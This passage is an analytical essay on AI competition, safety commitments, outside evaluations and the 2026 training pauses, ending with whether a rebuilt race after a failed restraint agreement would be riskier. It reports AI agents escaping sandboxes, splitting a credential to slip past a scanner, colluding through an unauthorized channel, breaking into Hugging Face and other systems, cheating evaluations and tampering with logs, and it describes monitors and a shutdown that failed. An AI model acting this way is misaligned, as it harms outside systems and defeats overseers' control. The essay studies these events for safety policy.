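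Reporting has since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on launch day. Six days later, the company added a warning that not having observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on use inside the company and on the model's ability to improve AI, subjects that hardly came up in 2024.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can produce such improvements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial pressure also works against safety. California law probably explains the punctual reports of 2026 at least as well. Since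 January, it has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised, in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the research institute GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

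Anthropic gave up this commitment on February 24, 2026. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. "[W]e cannot commit to following them unilaterally," it writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

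Anthropic admits that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses alone while others press on with weak protections. It therefore dropped the promise in anticipation of a worse race. Many people in the industry share its view of the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking for tools to slow development, and that signatories acknowledged no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

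In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on what its rivals do. They mainly concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
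- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the three promises requires a delay in the most dangerous case, a close race against a rival whose precautions are weak or unknown. A reconstitution race would probably be like this, since neither side would have strong evidence about what the other was doing in secret. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it delayed a training run later that year, but a rival can rely on that freedom much less than on a promise.

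OpenAI's clause, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, is narrower. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment. If two companies both followed these conditions and could see each other's safeguards, the conditions would keep them from loosening their rules in turn until none were left.

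In the same revision, and without such conditions, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has also criticized a second Anthropic document, a "frontier compliance framework" that supplements the company's main policy. He calls it weaker and says it contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the exchange that followed, in which Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. That argument is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but a company under pressure can use the same flexibility to put off an expensive precaution.

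### How long outside evaluators had

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. METR did not assess the model's alignment or risks from misuse, such as help with biological weapons. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities over ten business days, using five tasks, to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR again did not assess alignment.

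That is half as long, but the two evaluations covered different companies and had different aims, so they do not establish a trend. There seems to be no comparable public figure for AISI, which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

More time would not have solved every problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

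METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't determine whether that has happened, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Anthropic gave METR much more of that access in the autumn. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is missing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. But competition reduced what the public could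 check, and findings that were more useful to rivals were more likely to be redacted. Withholding them may have been right, since speeding up other developers could also be dangerous.

The companies could also influence the other reports. Anthropic could edit the summary on Opus 5.5 before METR approved the final text. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

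Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. Such arrangements are voluntary, and some companies want them to stay that way. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

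### Models held back

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026). Amodei says the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He has also written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz 2026). The four-month delay was therefore about as long as a typical lead.

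This is the best evidence that a company in a close race can still wait. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions were costly but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Anthropic could also keep using the models internally, so it lost sales but did not necessarily slow its research.

OpenAI said on August 7, 2026, that it was delaying Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It released the model less than four weeks later. The US government imposed some of the year's other delays. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to put off the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). These delays show that a government can slow companies down, but not that the companies would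 have waited on their own.

A company can also release a model in stages to its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Existing tests had missed some of the model's faults, which appeared only when a limited number of staff used it under monitoring. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website. In another, it split a credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

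OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases. It then restored limited access. The method worked because few people had access to the model and OpenAI was willing to revoke it. It was not harmless, though, because the model had already escaped its sandbox and acted on the public internet.

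### Rivalry and other causes

Competition most clearly explains two of these cuts, Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and its redactions to METR's report, because Anthropic gave that reason itself. Competition probably also led OpenAI to shorten its tests, though most of the people who said so were anonymous. Other changes look like safety shortcuts but have different or mixed causes.

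In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. Teams had been rushing to meet the shorter deadline, and in one case they ran three days over it to do the tests better, so testing less often may have improved safety.

After disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic stopped all such testing in the summer of 2026 to contain the models.

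A security change from May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of rules for protecting model weights, no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Anthropic explained that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting past the model's filters than from a few employees stealing the model. This may well have been true of a commercial model in 2025. In a reconstitution race, however, the main threat would be the rival state, and the standard did not cover insiders like Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

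Some safety work has weakened simply because it is getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. A developer with no rivals would face the same difficulty but could wait for better tests.

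People inside the companies disagree about how bad the situation is overall. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but thinks the company is trying its best. Neither named a specific test that a developer had dropped, and companies rarely publish how many hours they spend on testing. Far less public evidence exists about Chinese developers, who would be on the other side of the race.

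The results of past shortcuts are also a poor guide to the results of future ones. As far as anyone knows, testers missed no catastrophic ability in GPT-4o when they compressed testing into a week in 2024. But that model was too weak to do much damage, and the testers had expected it to pass. By 2026, OpenAI had an internal model that could break out of its sandbox, which the company had not predicted from its standard tests.

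## The AI training pauses of 2026 and how work restarted

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training some of their most advanced models and later started again. These are the only known cases of frontier AI work stopping and restarting, but they differ considerably from a treaty's collapse. The pauses lasted weeks rather than years, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Both kept their staff, chips and code, so they had nothing to rebuild. They had stopped because something had gone wrong, and could restart once they thought they had fixed it. After a failed agreement, work would restart because of something a rival had done, whether or not anyone had solved a safety problem.

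| Company | Work that stopped | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking tests of unreleased models, after an outage on July 4 | a few days |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | two weeks, from late July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | several weeks, after late July |
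| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | reportedly eleven days, from late September |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies, or agents, each in its own sandbox without permission to use the internet or contact the others. The agents escaped their sandboxes, shared their discoveries and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

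OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these runs lacked the safeguards on the models customers use, which include standing instructions, filters and a second program that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had tested with fewer safeguards because it wanted to know what the models could do. When it later repeated the tests with the ordinary ChatGPT setup, it found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

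OpenAI also had programs that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not used the monitors because it underestimated the system. By that account, the omission was more a misjudgment than a safety shortcut, though monitoring is expensive, which may have made it easier to leave out.

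OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. The people in charge did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with one another. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the two events until July 20.

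This was the worst restart of the year. OpenAI had repaired the outage without finding out what the agents had been doing, and there is no sign that a deadline forced it to skip that step. One team had seen the first escape, and a different team decided whether to continue. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the agents' behavior. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked over six days and produced a 91-page report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated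 answers, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized channel. Redwood said the agents were seeking a high score rather than pursuing any longer-term scheme.

The effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how agents had obtained their answers, though some agents had concluded from a public description of the test that it would. The test itself also encouraged them to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. When OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run, it found that this sort of cheating had become more common as training went on because the training had rewarded it, a problem that a better sandbox would not fix.

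### Two weeks off, and a slower return

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. During that time, it strengthened the research environments, had people and models attack them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more of the work.

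OpenAI restarted work gradually. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to new, more secure environments. A hurried government would be tempted to put the jobs that raise capability first. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release, were still on hold. So was the largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved.

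Under the new rules, monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it looks like a serious breach and the on-call staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the run.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, with large differences between jobs. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of it, because the model has to attempt every task. With a fixed number of chips, a job limited only by inference would take 36 days instead of 30, and six months of such work would take about five weeks longer. A developer could avoid the delay by using a fifth more chips for those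 jobs, which a well-funded crash program could afford. Few AI safeguards have a published estimate of the compute they need.

The other costs are harder to measure. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research but gives no figure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April onward, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In a rebuild, it would be easier to buy chips than to find 150 such engineers.

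OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, ten days after describing it as on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that some smaller experiments were still on hold. It doesn't specify which results from the smaller runs led to the decision to restart.

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, did not come from the restarted run, which was for later versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the next model was still due soon and that the slowdown would affect later releases, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So the pause set OpenAI back less in the short run than a halt to "frontier training" might suggest.

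Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. To test whether Astra would cheat, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and planted targets nearby that a cheating model might attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a set of attempts to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

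These are large improvements, and OpenAI published them before the release. But OpenAI had designed the planted targets around a failure it already knew about. They could show that Astra would not repeat July's behavior in a similar setting, though not what Astra or its successors might do in a different one.

### The second escape

On September 20, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission. While working on an information-search task, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours.

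The detection OpenAI had added since July therefore worked well, but the ability to stop a run did not, and that ability matters more as models get faster. The model in this case only consulted a chatbot, but the July agents had needed four hours to work out a cheat for an entire test.

OpenAI reported the escape on September 25 and stopped training its most advanced models again. It promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient and adds that the full extent of the September problem was unclear. Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before July 20, some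 of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

The second pause reportedly lasted eleven days, though OpenAI announced the restart only on October 23. OpenAI had barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, surrounded by several layers of isolation. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack those layers, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

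OpenAI had also red-teamed its environments in August but missed the route that a model used in September. The October search may have missed something too, but a model with no outside connection could do far less with it. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems come up, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

### What Anthropic stopped

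Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make one necessary. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July prompted the pause, including the one in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code during an AISI test. The pause must have fallen largely in August, which makes Anthropic's earlier statement hard to understand.

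Anthropic's repairs resembled OpenAI's. Nolan reports that the company built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It has published less than OpenAI about the order in which work resumed, so its restart is harder to judge.

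In the autumn Anthropic went further. It has reportedly put off pre-training until at least January 2027 and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. The wait would apply to internal use, before the model could help build its successor. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 took ten business days, so 14 days would be about enough for one such test. It would not have been enough for GPT-4, because testers found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

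### Calls for a slower pace, and what binds anyone

The pauses came amid a wider campaign. In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. The signatories included Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

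Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." This proved partly wrong in the following weeks, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without waiting for the other. But both had just had accidents, and both resumed work within weeks. He may well be right that no company would unilaterally stop for long enough to lose its position.

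In September the leaders of both companies called for a slower pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of misaligned agents behaves. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

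Amodei argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a halt under a restraint agreement would waste much of that time unless researchers could keep studying alignment on strong models.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to align models and have outsiders confirm it, and he rejects a full stop. In a second essay in November, he outlined a law with five parts. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also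 set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without much human involvement, and would pace frontier AI development more generally.

Amodei notes there that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a government document, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord apparently did not require them, since Amodei would hardly need to propose a law if companies already had to comply. President Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it led China and meant to stay ahead.

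Almost none of these commitments are binding. OpenAI set the conditions for its own restarts and decided for itself when it had met them. Anthropic can end its arrangement with embedded evaluators, just as it dropped its earlier promise to pause. The staff statement is a request to the government, and the US–China talks have produced no limits on training. California's law binds large developers, but its reporting duty would not have prevented either of OpenAI's escapes. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack.

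### Were the restarts careful or rushed?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan in an early September interview that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. OpenAI's failed shutdown later that month supports his view.

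Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the companies are addressing the right problem. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had stopped staff from using a model that kept working around its restrictions, then restored access with better monitoring. Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for describing the episode in detail. But he argued that a model that ignores its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task is fundamentally misaligned, and that monitoring only makes the resulting incidents rarer.

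Mowshowitz raised a similar doubt about August. Altman had said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." Mowshowitz reasoned that either the misalignment had appeared in models that had no contact with the agents' unauthorized channel, or OpenAI had kept models that did have contact with it instead of reverting to earlier versions. The company had not said which. Besides building better sandboxes, it had quarantined the model mainly responsible for the attack and expanded its alignment training. Still, the second escape fits his view that containment was restraining models that kept trying to escape.

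Some Chinese commentators quoted by 刘 were more cynical, suspecting marketing or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. They pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell the difference. The reports of July and September make this less plausible, because a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to reveal that its agents had broken into another firm's servers and that its shutdown system had failed.

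On the evidence so far, OpenAI restarted work in a careful order in August but moved too early. The company brought jobs back one by one, gave safety work priority and kept the largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It then resumed the largest run before it had a working automatic shutdown, which it could have tested by triggering a false alarm. The October restart was better because OpenAI first let its own models try to break the new defenses.

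OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. It took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion, and 刘 notes that some OpenAI investors were disappointed. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But a visible disaster would have frightened investors, and Nolan thinks the two companies had begun to compete over which looked more attentive to safety. A secret state program would face the pressure to hurry without that reward for caution.

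The September pause is the more encouraging of OpenAI's two. OpenAI had already lost time in the summer, and the escape had done little known harm, yet the company paused training again within a week. A government in a reconstitution race would have to do the same while believing that its rival was still training.

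## Would a rebuild be more dangerous than the first race?

A restraint agreement, unlike the company pauses of 2026, might hold for years before it failed, and by then the staff, chips and methods would all be different. Some of these changes would make a rebuild more dangerous than the first race, and others would make it safer.

### Chips and methods that pile up

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a halt would raise the risk of catastrophe, partly through overhang, the build-up of unused computing power. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued during a halt, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers who could suddenly use all of it would leap to far stronger models. When progress is gradual, researchers can correct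 each model's faults as they appear and use older, well-tested models to check the new one, but after a leap they might get only one attempt to correct the new model's faults.

Methods improve even faster than chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B in 2025 with less than a quarter of the operations it used for GPT-4. The newer model still scored about 14 points higher on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of AI ability. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* (2026), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped advancing, someone with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four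 and a half.

If both trends continued through a halt, a fixed budget would go this much further at the end of it:

| Length of halt | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | about 4 times |
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 23 times | about 50 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 180 times | about 700 times |

The figures for methods are probably too high, because a halt would limit the chips researchers need for their experiments. Carlsmith expects this to slow progress, though he adds that AI models doing research could speed it up again. Even so, over a few years the rules on research would affect the size of the jump much more than any rule on making better chips.

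Overhang increases the jump in capability between one tested model and the next, but a model trained just after a three-year halt would still be weaker than the one that three years of uninterrupted racing would have produced.

Belrose writes that once someone seems to be catching up during a pause, political pressure mounts to lift the limits quickly instead of phasing them out. She also expects careless researchers to move abroad and other governments to rush ahead, but those predictions don't fit a joint halt by the United States and China as well, because much of her essay concerns a pause that only some countries join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved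 its goal. An AI agreement modeled on them could easily end all at once.

### Overhang in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event had interrupted a steady trend and better inputs had then produced a rapid catch-up. He found one partial example, the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, because the Second World War had diverted industry to other work. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get these engines, the record rose rapidly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

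Other possible examples of a catch-up after a pause were unconvincing. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so there was no sign that years of better manufacturing had suddenly made alcohol cheap. Progress in optical cables did pause and then catch up, but only because the next generation needed three improvements at once to work.

One reader cited the navies of the 1930s in response to the survey. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers until the end of 1936, but aircraft kept improving during that time. By the reader's count, which gave small carriers less weight, the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War.

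Heninger found that some of the available tonnage figures were wrong by a factor of ten. A naval specialist added that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan. The example is therefore weak evidence of overhang, but it better supports the claim that a resumed race can be much larger than the earlier one, because a frightened government spends far more.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely and usually leave stricter rules in place. A ban also drives away investors and students. If AI developers stop buying chips, chipmakers have less reason to improve them.

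The first two reasons apply to a regulator that relaxes a rule in peacetime. They are much less convincing for a collapse, in which two governments would drop the rules together and pay for the work themselves. The third still applies, and it suggests that the chip figures in the table are also too high. Heninger concludes that AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. That seems too confident, since almost no important technology has gone through a complete ban and a complete reversal. But his survey suggests that a fiftyfold jump would be extreme.

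### Scattered teams, old tests and lost trust

Heninger expects that if a ban lasts more than a few years, specialists will change careers and students will choose other fields. Rehiring takes longer than raising money, a problem the Americans had when they returned to Pacific nuclear testing in 1962. This loss of experience is worrying because a rebuild could begin with new staff who had never seen a frontier model misbehave during training.

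A halt need not disperse all staff equally, however. It would put engineers who train larger models out of work but give inspectors and testers more to do. An agreement that kept existing models in use would also need people to maintain them. The rebuild might then start with a higher share of safety staff than the original race had, although governments might assign those staff to other work.

Tests also become outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI progress is already outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. During a halt, testers could catch up with existing models, but they could not try their tests on models that had not been built yet. A larger jump in capability after the halt would make passing those tests less informative.

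A collapse of restraint would also damage trust. Carlsmith thinks that people can make an AI race look worse than it is by describing it, as they often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

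A secret violation, however, would lead both governments to expect the worst of each other. A government that had disbanded its own program in good faith might be especially unwilling to wait a second time.

But the mistrust doesn't always last. The Soviet Union signed a test ban less than two years after ending the moratorium. An AI agreement could also fail without anyone cheating, for instance if a country outside it caught up. In that case the United States and China might race again while trusting each other about as much as before.

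### What people did with the time

The case for a safer rebuild depends mostly on what people did during the halt. Amodei thinks extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2023, because of what researchers could do with it. Carlsmith asks "time for what?" in an appendix on the same question.

Carlsmith's main answer is alignment research. Human researchers are few and slow, so if the problem is hard and they work alone, they will need a very long halt. AI models could do much of the work faster, but only if the agreement allows enough chips for them and lets researchers use fairly capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose another approach, which is to enhance human intelligence and let the enhanced people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. If the agreement failed after three years, that plan would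 have achieved almost nothing, whereas AI-assisted alignment research might have achieved a good deal.

Belrose expected a halt to produce an alignment "winter." Before GPT-3 in 2020, she writes, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked on theories that mostly proved to be of little use. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to studying GPT-4, which she considered already well aligned.

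The objection that safety researchers need stronger models to study is much weaker now. The models of 2026 cheat on tests and break out of sandboxes, so researchers could study serious misbehavior for years without training anything stronger. They still could not be sure that a fix that worked on these models would work on later ones.

Her other objection, that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, is harder to answer. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models less harmful and much more useful. If she is right, the research that makes a rebuild safer also adds to the overhang. An agreement could limit this by restricting who sees the results, though safety methods do the most good when every developer has them.

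A halt would also allow time for better tests. Nobody yet knows how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, and finding out doesn't require a new frontier model. Trials with human participants could take as long as they need. These gains are more dependable than a breakthrough in alignment, because testers already know roughly what to measure.

Fewer developers might join the second race, because governments would have spent years licensing and inspecting data centers and some companies would have left the field or merged. In most race models, fewer racers means less danger. But Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate control of AI, and Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines raises the same concern in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. A single national project may be less likely to cause an accident but more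 able to abuse its power.

Everyone would also know more about the danger than the first time. Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," Axios reports, and he later said developers might have to slow down so society could prepare. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would see the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. They would probably still think so after the agreement failed. But Khrushchev and Kennedy knew what fallout does, and although this made their testers more careful, it did not stop either country from resuming tests.

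Some monitoring might survive too. Inspectors would have lists of chips and data centers, and recording equipment would already be in the buildings. The monitoring would help most if both governments kept it running after abandoning the limits, since each could see that the other had not yet finished. But a government that wanted secrecy could expel the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centers where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. This could deter cheating, but it would also give each side a reason to strike early in a crisis.

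### An AI Manhattan Project

Americans were proposing a government-run AI program long before there was any agreement to restrain AI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Congress would give companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give the project priority for supplies. The recommendation itself set no safety conditions.

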